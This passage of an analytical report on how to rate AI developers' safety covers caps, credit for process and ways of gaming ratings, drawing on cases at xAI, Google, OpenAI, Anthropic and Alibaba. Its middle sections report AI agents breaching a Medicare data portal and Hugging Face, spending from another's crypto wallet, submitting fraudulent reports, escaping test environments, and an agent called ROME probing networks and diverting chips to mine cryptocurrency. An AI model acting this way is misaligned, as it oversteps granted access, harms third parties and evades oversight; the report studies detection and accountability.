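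This is good evidence that examiners learn something that the accounts do not show. It is less useful for choosing between an average and a cap, because a composite can predict failure well without showing how much each component contributed. To compare the rules, a researcher would have to apply each one to the same past component grades and see which best separated the banks that later failed from those that survived. The result might still not apply to AI, where raters seldom have an examiner's access.

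Ratings also affect what happens to banks, which makes their accuracy hard to measure. Suppose examiners give 100 banks a poor rating, and 20 of those would fail if left alone. If supervisors then make the banks fix their problems and this saves ten, only ten fail, and the rating looks half as predictive as it was. Ratings affect lending too. Kupiec and colleagues (2017), also cited in the proposal, found that downgraded banks had substantially lower loan growth after adjusting for some other factors. Fewer new loans could make a weak bank safer, or deprive it of income it needs.

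An AI rater would have far less data. Suppose developers with poor ratings have a 30% chance of a serious incident each year, and those with good ratings have a 10% chance. A study would need about 60 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With nine developers split roughly evenly between the groups, collecting that much data would take about thirteen years.

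Tracking individual systems would produce evidence sooner, because nine developers have many more than nine products. A rater could record each system's score and its developer's process score, then check a year later which had better predicted incidents. Systems from one company share staff and filters, so 50 of them would provide less evidence than 50 independent cases. But the comparison would still test whether a good process score adds any information about a product beyond the product's own test results.

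## Decide how much credit process has earned

Raters mostly read about an AI developer's controls instead of observing them in use, and a developer can describe an admirable process that was never applied to the product causing trouble. Raters should therefore give credit for a process only if it governed the system in question and prevented, detected or corrected harm from it.

Larkfield's process can pass this test for Heron, which went through outside testing before launch, but it fails at the first step for Wren because the rule for small models exempted it from the full review.

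Prevention deserves more credit than a late repair, and a rater can put rough numbers on the difference:

share of harm avoided = 1 − (harm that happened / harm that would have happened without the process)

Suppose Wren would give children 1,000 dangerous answers a week, or 52,000 a year. A review that kept Wren off the market until Larkfield fixed it would prevent all of them. Monitoring that found the problem after four weeks, followed by a week of repairs, would allow 5,000 and prevent about 90%. If a journalist found the problem after 40 weeks and repairs again took a week, the fix would prevent 21%, and the journalist would deserve most of the credit.

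A rater has to estimate how much harm a safety process prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A year without incidents is poor evidence of prevention, since incidents may have gone unnoticed. A decision that changed what the company did is better evidence, especially if it cost the company money.

A developer should also get credit only for the systems its process covered. Larkfield scores 90 for process, but its full review governed only two of its three systems, so the credit falls to 60 if each system counts equally. If systems are weighted by users instead, and Heron has 12 million weekly users and Plover 8 million, the review covered 20 million of 80 million users and the credit falls to 22.5. Weighting by users suits everyday harms. Inherent risk would be a better weight for catastrophic misuse, which can hurt people who have never used the product,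 and Larkfield would then score higher because Heron, which the review covered, would count for more.

All this applies to a rating of how well a developer manages risk, or of how far it can be trusted with its next model. In a rating of present risk, the test is useful only for checking whether the estimates of residual risk rely on safeguards that don't work.

Four developers have public records detailed enough for the test. Their overall grades in the AI Safety Index changed as follows. The first column and the earlier harm grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), and the rest come from its 2026 edition.

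| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Current harms, July 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- to B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | B to C |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | C+ to C |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | D+ to F |

The harm grades aren't fully comparable across editions. The 2026 edition added indicators for major incidents and military use, so a company could have dropped a grade without behaving any worse.

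### xAI and the Grok images

In July 2025, SaferAI gave xAI 57% and Anthropic 7% for setting a risk tolerance, according to a grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute. Setting a risk tolerance means stating how much risk a company will accept, ideally as the probability of a given amount of damage. Unlike Anthropic, xAI had put numbers in its framework.

SaferAI also scored how well companies put their tolerance into practice by specifying which measurements would indicate danger and how strong the safeguards would then have to be. xAI got 18% and Anthropic 36%. xAI got 75% for putting numbers on its danger thresholds, but only 5% for stating how securely it would hold a model that crossed them, and 10% for a policy of halting development until adequate safeguards existed. Although this practical part carried 65% of the weight, xAI still led on the two parts combined, 31% to 26%.

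The scandal of early 2026 involved a deployed product, Grok's image generator. According to news reports cited by the Future of Life Institute, it produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X during one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it produced about 3 million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children.

Safety frameworks deal with severe risks, so the pages that xAI's 57% was based on probably did not apply to an image generator. If another review covered the product, it did not prevent the harm. On 4 January, xAI publicly responded by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On 15 January, it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have made about 1.8 million more images in the eleven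 days between those statements. Investigators then found that people could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

The measures on X earn xAI a little credit for correction. They would earn more if they had come before the public outcry or had covered the app.

The images were probably not the only reason xAI's overall grade fell to an F. For the first time since the index began, the company also failed to return the institute's survey. Its risk assessment grade rose over the year, from F to D-, while its current harms grade fell to F. The 57% would have been a very poor forecast of how xAI would handle its products, though SaferAI never offered it as one.

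### Google and the late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until weeks later. People were already using the model by then, so it too was a deployed system.

The delay doesn't show that Google skipped its safety tests. If staff finished them before launch, the process may have worked, though outsiders couldn't check. If they didn't, Google let people use a model it hadn't finished testing. A late report can settle this only if it shows when the tests took place and who approved the release based on the results. Until then, a rater should withhold credit for that launch but not record the delay as a harm to users.

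In October 2024, Google DeepMind scored twice as much as Meta in SaferAI's ratings. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had overtaken it in July 2025. SaferAI was by then grading only written frameworks, so Google DeepMind's lower score was not a penalty for the Gemini delay. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, attributed the low score to a lack of firm commitments in Google's policies, despite some good safety research.

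Google DeepMind replied that the ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account. That is true, but it would also be true of a company whose safety practices were worse than its documents described.

The Future of Life Institute published its own grades on the same day as SaferAI. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced them. A year later, Google DeepMind's overall grade rose from C- to C, but its grade for current harms fell from C+ to C. Reviewers cited the lawsuits over its chatbots among their reasons for concern.

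In one of those lawsuits, Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drove his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, to take his own life in October 2025 after simulating a romantic relationship with him. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's spokesperson answered that the chatbot had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. If both accounts are accurate, a safeguard repeatedly detected the danger, but the conversation continued. Google could claim some credit for detection, but not much, because a recurring warning sign should lead to something stronger than the same referral.

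### OpenAI's internal agents

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the July 2026 index, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+. Two reviewers singled out the range of risks OpenAI tests for. The index covered evidence only up to 3 June, before OpenAI had found most of what its own agents were doing.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The main cases, together with one model that OpenAI decided not to release, involved these systems:

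| System | Status | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent researching medical spending | Internal | Broke into an Australian Medicare data portal on 19 June | Recorded the breach by 12 August |
| "Highly persistent" research model | Internal | Downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission in June | Later tightened security and monitoring |
| Model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family | In testing | Spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June | Discovered it in September |
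| Research prototype and other models | Prototype internal; the models were in testing | Broke into Hugging Face in July | Deactivated the prototype |
| Automated grader | Internal | Tried to upload fraudulent reports on 6 October | Disclosed it by 16 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreleased | Did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | Cancelled the release |

None of these harms came from a customer using a public product. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that six earlier disclosures also involved only unreleased models in training and evaluation. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype in the Hugging Face case. A cap based only on public products would have missed all of these cases.

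The wallet case comes closest to involving a public system. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on the day a model from the same family made the unauthorised payment. The company didn't learn of the payment until September, so it can't have considered the payment when it decided to preview the model.

The Medicare breach has the fullest timeline. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's security team found the breach during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare,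 29 days later.

OpenAI sent that email to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of the delay, and the Australian government for the rest. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information.

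OpenAI's process did not prevent this breach and detected it late. It still deserves some credit for detection, since the company found the breach itself and reported it to an agency that apparently hadn't noticed. The delay matters because the same fault can cause more incidents before anyone repairs it. If at least 10 of the 19 cases fell in May and June, they came at a rate of at least one every six days. At that rate, a fault that goes unnoticed for 54 days would allow about nine more incidents on average.

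The Hugging Face break-in followed a similar course. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had found the underlying behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. If monitoring had caught the behaviour then, it might have stopped the break-in.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already identified part of the reason OpenAI had these failures despite earning the best grade for risk assessment. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI's grade rested mostly on tests of flagship models, and those tests did little to control agents already working inside the company.

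Part of the process may even have made things worse. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the research model's answers correct although the model had obtained data without permission. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that the Hugging Face break-in may have happened because similar graders rewarded cheating in earlier training runs. If so, a rater should count that control against OpenAI, because it reinforced the cheating it should have discouraged.

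OpenAI then made substantial repairs. Forlini quotes the company as saying that it blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended monitoring to all such traffic. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced a pause in model training. These are the company's own descriptions, but readers can check them against later incidents. OpenAI disclosed the October case within ten days, compared with nearly three months for the Medicare case. One quick disclosure isn't much evidence of a trend, and the October model was itself a grader, so the repairs hadn't fixed everything.

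The strongest case for giving OpenAI credit is GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one measuring whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its actions properly.

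In this case the tests applied to the system, revealed a problem and changed a decision. The model would have gone into ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, the following month, so the decision was costly and protected many people. But cancelling a public launch does not by itself protect outsiders from copies running inside the company, where the earlier incidents arose. Comparing a model with the previous one is also a weak test if the previous one behaved badly.

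OpenAI's overall grade in the index fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, but the reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June, before the breaches were discovered or the launch was cancelled. A rater updating the grade should lower it for the control of internal agents and raise it for decisions about release. Averaging the two into a single grade for "OpenAI's process" would hide the most useful finding from the case, which is that the company handled release decisions well but controlled its internal agents badly.

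### Anthropic's restrictions and its pause pledge

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release because of its hacking ability. It at first limited access to the US and UK governments and about 50 American companies, according to *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a news summary by Kate Chaney, an Australian member of parliament. By June 2026 Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries.

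This was a deployed system with restricted access, and the process passes both parts of the test because it governed what was probably Anthropic's most dangerous model at the time and kept most potential attackers away from it. But the credit should shrink as more organisations get access. If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance per year of letting somebody misuse the model, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is about 5% with 52 organisations and about 18% with 202. Anthropic could reply that the additional organisations are defenders who will find and repair flaws in their own software, and a rater should count that benefit if there is evidence for it.

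Fable 5 is harder to judge. The US Commerce Department suspended it on national security grounds within days of its release, but that isn't evidence that its safeguards had failed, because a government can restrict a well-protected model for strategic reasons. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic also can't take credit for any harm the suspension prevented, since the Commerce Department made the decision. A rater judging Anthropic's own process would need to know how often attackers got past Fable 5's safeguards during those few days.

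Anthropic kept its limits on military use even when doing so cost it money. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract allowing any lawful use, and insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost the contract, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label previously meant for foreign entities. But Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude in the case of the Iranian school. He maintained that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. That may be right, but his uncertainty suggests that Anthropic can refuse a contract more easily than it can detect what a customer does after signing one.

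The company has also weakened its promise to pause. In its earlier policy, it committed to stopping on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The 2026 version replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer on the institute's panel said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A pledge that has never paused anything earns no credit under the test, so a developer loses none by weakening it. The change does matter to a rating of how far to trust the developer with its next model, because the rater now has less reason to expect that Anthropic would stop. A developer rating is about what one company will do, so it doesn't depend on whether a pause by one careful company would do much good if its rivals carried on. A defender of the change could make that argument about the risk from the whole industry.

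Anthropic's overall score rose only from 2.64 to 2.66 in a year. Reviewers may have credited the company for restricting a dangerous model about as much as they penalized it for weakening a promise, but the institute doesn't publish individual grades, so outsiders can't tell.

### Do developers keep their promises?

Developers other than Anthropic also retreated on pausing. In 2025, SaferAI graded developers' policies on halting development until adequate safeguards exist, giving Meta 90%, Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI 10% each. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, so Meta's 90% was for wording that did not last.

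A rater can allow for this by weighting each promise by the chance that it will still be in force when someone needs it. If a company has a 30% chance each year of withdrawing a promise, the promise has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of lasting three years. The 30% is invented, but even with a much lower figure, a written promise would deserve less credit than a control already in use.

Whistleblowing allows a more direct comparison between promises and conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, and reviewers praised some of their reporting channels and protections. But even the leaders scored at or near zero on some of the later steps, such as standards for investigating a complaint. The panel also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records that didn't match their policies. It criticized Meta most harshly, which enforced an agreement forbidding criticism of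 the company.

A panel of experts made these judgements from news reports and company documents, which probably make conduct look worse than it is. An engineer punished for speaking up may call a journalist, but the public may never hear about a manager who listened and fixed the problem. For companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, the panel found no reported retaliation, but also almost no policies to assess.

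A study of whether developers keep their promises would need to start with a complete list of dated commitments, compiled before the researchers check the outcomes. It should count withdrawals separately. Suppose a developer makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one and withdraws three before they come due. Counting only the promises that came due gives a success rate of 86%, while counting all ten gives 60%. A developer could raise the first figure by withdrawing any promise it expected to break.

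The study would also need to record how hard each promise was to keep. A developer can easily keep a promise to publish a blog post about safety every year. Anthropic's refusal to sign the Pentagon contract is better evidence than many such posts, because the company had a strong reason to sign.

Publishing a report late should count as a partial failure. Google eventually published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but anyone deciding whether to use the model in its first weeks didn't have it. A yes-or-no count would treat Google the same as either a developer that never published or one that published on time.

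### Process grades and harm grades

If good process reliably made products safer, developers with better process grades should also have better grades for current harms. The table compares the institute's July 2026 letter grades for the three domains closest to process with its grades for current harms. The last column is the average of the three process grades on the grade-point scale.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Current harms | Average process grade |
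|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B- | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C | 2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C- | C | 2.00 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- | 1.43 |
| xAI | D- | D | F | F | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- | C- | 0.47 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | F | C- | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | 0.00 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | 0.00 |

This supports giving credit for process less strongly than it first appears to. The correlation between the average process grade and the harm grade is about 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, but nearly all of it comes from the gap between the three leaders and the other six companies. Among those six, the correlation is about 0.02. Alibaba and Z.ai both have an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, the best harm grade outside the top three. Meta has much better process grades than either but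 a worse harm grade.

Nine companies are too few to settle the matter. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.08 to 0.93 for the true correlation, from almost no relationship to a very close one. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine companies would have only about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant result, and it would take about 29 companies to raise that chance to 80%. The calculation also assumes a random sample and roughly normally distributed scores, but these nine developers were hand-picked and their scores are letter grades.

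The harm grades have problems too. They rest partly on benchmarks, and a developer can train a model to do well on these without having a whistleblowing policy or a board committee. One reviewer said passing the benchmarks showed only "basic functionality". The risk assessment domain mostly covers tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, so a company could neglect it entirely and still sell a chatbot that refuses most harmful requests.

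Reviewers' general impressions of a developer may also make its process and harm grades correlate. A reviewer who has just read about Anthropic's careful testing might judge its incidents slightly more leniently, which would produce a correlation even if the testing had prevented nothing. A better comparison would have one group of reviewers grade process and another grade harms, with neither seeing the other's evidence.

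Alibaba and Z.ai may have adopted some of their safety processes because of regulation. Chinese rules require measures such as security assessments before release, labels on AI-generated content and refusals of certain requests. The institute says both companies' ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment. If those rules made a chatbot safer, the rater should lower its estimate of the chatbot's residual risk, but should not assume that the developer would take the same care with a product the rules don't cover.

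Meta's low harm grade illustrates the opposite problem, in which a process may have worked until someone overruled it. Court filings made public in January 2026 alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use romantic AI companions despite repeated warnings from Meta's staff. Meta called that account inaccurate and selective. A New Mexico jury later found the company liable for endangering children on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million, but Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial, so the verdict isn't clear evidence about them. If the allegation is true, the staff who detected the danger should get individual credit, but the company shouldn't, because its management went ahead despite the warnings.

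During a routine training run at Alibaba, an experimental agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted the company's chips to mining cryptocurrency. The research team, which later described the episode in a paper, missed it, but Alibaba's firewall flagged the unusual traffic. Alibaba had an F for risk assessment, while OpenAI, with the best grade, took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because an agent with permission to browse the web is harder to pick out than one secretly mining cryptocurrency. But it suggests that a better index could record which control caught each incident, how long that took, and whether the company repaired the cause.

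## Guard against gaming and set the terms for repair

A cap gives a developer a strong reason to deal with its worst system. Developer A, with 85 for process and 80, 75 and 20 for its systems, could raise its rating from 40 to 81.3 by withdrawing the worst one. But any trick that stopped the rater from counting that system would raise the rating about as much, and may take less work than repairing it.

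A sharp threshold strengthens the incentive to game a rating. The first cap in Larkfield's case held its score at 50 while any system scored below 40. Raising Wren's score from 39 to 40 would therefore raise Larkfield's from 50 to 75. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare cover, has a similar problem because only plans with at least four stars out of five earn bonuses. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended a continuous scale instead in *Replacing the Medicare Advantage quality bonus program* (2020). Developer A's ceiling moves with its worst system's score, which avoids the jump but still rewards A for hiding that system.

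### Keeping a risky model inside the company

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

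These employees were worried about safety, not ratings, but a rating that covered only public products would reward keeping models internal whatever the motive. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers may have strong strategic and economic incentives to keep their most advanced systems to themselves.

Limiting Wren to internal use would make it nearly harmless, because no children would be talking to it. The same limit might not make a powerful agent any safer. Suppose that releasing an agent like Heron would create a 0.001 yearly chance that customers' misuse causes a disaster. If only staff used it, that risk would mostly disappear, but the agent might carry out 2 million tasks a year without filters. If one task in 100,000 involved a dangerous action that nobody stopped, and one in 10,000 of those actions caused a disaster, the yearly risk would be 0.002.

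A rater may learn about such a model from the developer's own reports. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described "Model 2", which the company was using "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains but doesn't intend to release. If a developer is less open, the first sign may be an incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have reported models escaping their test environments.

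The rating should count every model that staff use for ordinary work and estimate its residual risk in that setting. How staff use a model should decide whether it counts, because a developer can call almost anything research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies the blurred boundary between research and ordinary work as one way for working internal systems to escape regulation. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) say that developers should provide information on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Developers could give some of this information to regulators privately.

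This rule still rewards restraint. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI should get credit for keeping the model away from outside attackers, but that credit should not extend to any copies already in use inside the company.

### Affiliates, new names and mergers

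American trucking firms with bad safety records sometimes register again under a new name. *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls them chameleon carriers. GAO flagged new applicants whose registration details matched those of an earlier firm with a motive to hide, such as a history of violations. It flagged 1,136 applicants in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Of the flagged applicants, 18% were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. GAO hadn't proved that each flagged firm was a chameleon, but the method did pick out dangerous firms, and the trucking regulator later adopted it.

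An AI rater could look for the same match and motive. If Wren disappeared after a bad finding and a new homework helper, Finch, appeared a week later, the rater could send Finch the prompts that Wren had failed and compare the answers. Finch should keep Wren's score until a full retest shows a real difference. FleetOwner's *FMCSA issues rule to stop 'reincarnated' carriers* (2012) describes a similar rule in trucking, under which the regulator combines a renamed firm's record with its predecessor's. Such rules do not end the practice. *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers' true colors*, from Harriet Hageman's office, promotes a bill to catch these firms when they register.

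Moving Wren to an affiliate would leave traces in company registers, terms of service and privacy notices. According to the rule's text as published by J. J. Keller, regulators may treat trucking firms as affiliates if they have common ownership, management, control or family ties. A rater could use a similar test that also considers who controls the safeguards. Wren would then still count against Larkfield if a partner sold it but Larkfield ran the model. In a genuine sale, the rater should transfer Wren's score to the buyer and lift the cap on Larkfield's rating. But if the rater doesn't cover the buyer, Wren will disappear from the ratings while 60 million people go on using it, so the rater should keep publishing Wren's grade separately.

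Larkfield could also split Wren into thirty apps with 2 million users each. Each app would have a yearly disaster risk of about 0.001 and would look as safe as Heron, but their combined risk would still be 0.03. The remedy is to treat products with the same model and safeguards as one system.

Merging products works in the other direction. When an insurer combined two Medicare Advantage contracts, it could apply the better star rating to everyone in both. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2018) found that insurers had moved over 4 million people, more than a fifth of all enrollees, between contracts since 2013 to get bonuses. More than 70% of enrollees seemed to be in plans with at least four stars, but without the mergers the share could have been as low as 50%.

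Congress then required the merged contract to take the weighted average of the old ratings. MedPAC says the opportunity was "narrowed, but not eliminated." The same would be true at Larkfield. If it merged Wren, which scores 20, with Plover, which scores 80 and has 8 million users, a simple average would give the combined product 50. Weighting by users would give it 27. A ceiling set 20 points above the worst system's score would still rise from 40 to 47. MedPAC had recommended a better rule, rating merged contracts as though they had never merged.

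Insurers also exploited the rule that a new contract starts with its parent company's average rating. One company ended a contract and moved more than 100,000 people into a new one, which got four stars without any results of its own. A new AI product should therefore never start with its developer's average rating.

### Withdrawing a product before the review

Banks provide the best evidence of this tactic. The largest ones must hold extra capital based on a score of how much their failure would damage the world's financial system. The requirement rises in steps, and the score depends on year-end figures.

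Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 large banks between 2010 and 2022, comparing those close to a step with the others before and after the requirement took effect in 2016. The two groups behaved similarly until then, but afterwards the banks near a step cut their derivatives much more at year-end. The requirement accounted for about €30 trillion of these temporary cuts, roughly half the usual year-end fall, even though these derivatives make up less than 7% of a bank's score.

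The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues that US data from 2018 to 2023 don't clearly show systematic window-dressing. American banks may well differ from the rest, but those data begin after the requirement took effect, so they can't show what changed. The comparison by Naylor and colleagues can show this, and it found that banks near a step changed more than the others, which a seasonal slowdown alone would not explain.

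Bank regulators want to replace the snapshot with an average. The Basel Committee has favoured daily figures in a consultation, and the Federal Reserve proposed averages for some of the indicators in March 2026. With a yearly average, Developer A would gain little by withdrawing its worst system for the month of the review, because eleven months at 40 and one at 81.3 average 43.4.

Under this rule, however, A would have to wait a year for full credit even if it withdrew the system for good. Since a quick reward is one of the main advantages of a cap, an AI rater might do better to raise A's score immediately and reverse the increase if the system returns within a year without passing a retest. The rater could also choose review dates at random. A product that disappears for one month a year would then still be in use at eleven reviews out of twelve, and old price lists and app-store histories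 would help reveal the gap.

### Disclosing less

Some American hospices don't submit quality data, even though they face a financial penalty for not doing so. *In Search of Hospice Information* found that for-profit hospices were less likely than non-profit ones to have results on the government's comparison site, and raised the concern that some were deliberately withholding bad results. Missing results don't prove this, because a hospice with few patients may have too little data to publish.

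A developer can raise its rating by withholding a low score if the rater assumes a higher one in its place. If the rater fills the gap with 60, Developer A can hide the system that scores 20 and raise its rating from 40 to 78.3. If the rater assumes 20, A gains nothing. Medicare has used a harsher assumption. When insurers merge contracts, a score that is missing because of a data integrity problem counts as zero, according to the actuarial firm Wakely (2024).

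A developer may have good reasons for saying little. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a promise that is too specific can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the company breaks it, according to ZURB. That could explain a vague plan for containing a runaway model, but hardly a missing test result. The rater can offer to test the product or to review the developer's evidence in confidence, and assume the worst only if the developer refuses both. Comparing each year's disclosures with the previous year's would show what the developer has stopped disclosing.

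### Side effects of a cap

A cap can weaken a developer's reasons to improve anything besides its worst system. While A's worst system scores 20, A's process score could fall from 85 to 22 without changing its rating of 40. One remedy is to count a quarter of the points above the cap. This would raise A's rating to 47.9, still well below B's 59.2. Ten more points for process would then add 1.25 to A's rating, while ten more for its worst system would add 7.9.

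Lowering an open-weight model's risk score as stronger open models appear stops an old release from capping its developer's rating forever. But if ten developers released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could claim that its own added no risk beyond that of the other nine. The rater should therefore compare a release only with models available before that week, then review the cap every six months.

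A developer with many products also has more chances of having its rating capped. That is fair if the rating measures present risk, but if it measures how well a developer manages risk, the cap could discourage a careful company from launching useful products. The rater should at least publish how many systems it checked and how many failed.

Despite these drawbacks, a cap immediately rewards a developer for fixing or withdrawing a dangerous product, and there is some evidence that public criticism leads to real work. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes an experiment based on a report that ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. One group of hospitals had its results published, managers in another received theirs privately, and a third group got no report. The hospitals with published results made significantly greater efforts to improve. The experiment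 tested publicity rather than a cap, and AI companies may respond differently from hospitals. Together with the evidence from banks and insurers, it suggests that organisations respond to ratings, but will settle for cosmetic changes if the rules allow them.

### Terms for repair

Before publishing a finding, the rater should tell the developer the results and the exact version tested. Two weeks' notice would be enough to catch an obvious mistake. But if Wren gives children 1,000 dangerous answers a week, it would give them 2,000 more in that time. When people may be in danger, the rater should immediately issue a provisional warning about the product and delay only the change to the company's rating.

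The developer also needs a way to contest the finding. FleetOwner reported that the American trucking rule provides for an administrative review before an order to stop operating takes effect. An AI rater could have someone uninvolved in the original finding decide the appeal by a fixed date and publish the reasons. Larkfield might show that the testers used an old version of Wren or scored its answers wrongly. It should not be able to argue that Heron is very safe, because the rule for combining scores already determines how much Heron's safety counts.

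After a repair, an independent tester should examine the version that ordinary users get, using prompts the developer has not seen. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Siméon Campos of SaferAI warned that AI labs could try to "game" the benchmarks used in regulation. Developers can also game a test by taking it repeatedly. If a system's true score is 35, the passing score is 40, and the error in each test has a standard deviation of 5, the system has a 16% chance of passing a single test but a 50% chance of passing at least one of four. If the rater averages all four results, the chance of passing falls to about 2%.

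A waiting period helps show whether a repair lasts. *Fluctuating Star Ratings and Medicare Advantage Bonuses* followed 552 contracts for about eight years and found that they crossed the four-star threshold, in either direction, an average of 1.6 times. Some of those crossings probably reflected chance or moving cutoffs rather than changes in quality. To avoid similar swings without delaying the whole reward, a rater could lift half the cap after a successful retest and the rest three months later. If A raised its worst system from 20 to 80, its rating would go from 40 to 60.8 and then to 81.7.

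Three months is long enough to expose common faults but not rare ones. An unrepaired flaw that causes an incident once a month on average has only a 5% chance of causing none in three months. For a flaw that causes one every six months on average, the chance is 61%.

The rater should keep a public record of past caps, listing the dates, system, cause and repair for each. Readers could then distinguish a company that had one bad product in five years from one that repairs something every year. A successful appeal should remove an entry, but a repair should not, because the earlier failure is still evidence about how the company manages risk. Medicare similarly places a warning icon next to plans with consistently low ratings. Six contracts received the icon for 2024, up from one the year before.

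### Two grades side by side

A rater could avoid a cap by publishing two grades and never combining them. Larkfield would get a B+ for its process and an F for its riskiest system, with Wren's name beside the F. Developer A would get 85 and 20, and Developer B would get 60 and 55.

Readers would lose the simple ranking, because A leads on one grade and B on the other. A journalist could not name the safer company without choosing which grade mattered more. Busy readers might look only at the first grade, and Larkfield would prefer to advertise the B+. It is hard to say how much people depend on a single score. In *Impact of Medicare Advantage Prescription Drug Plan Star Ratings on Enrollment*, five-star contracts averaged about 126,000 members, while those with two and a half stars or fewer averaged about 16,000. But the five-star contracts were also older and covered more plans, so the stars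 may explain only part of the difference.

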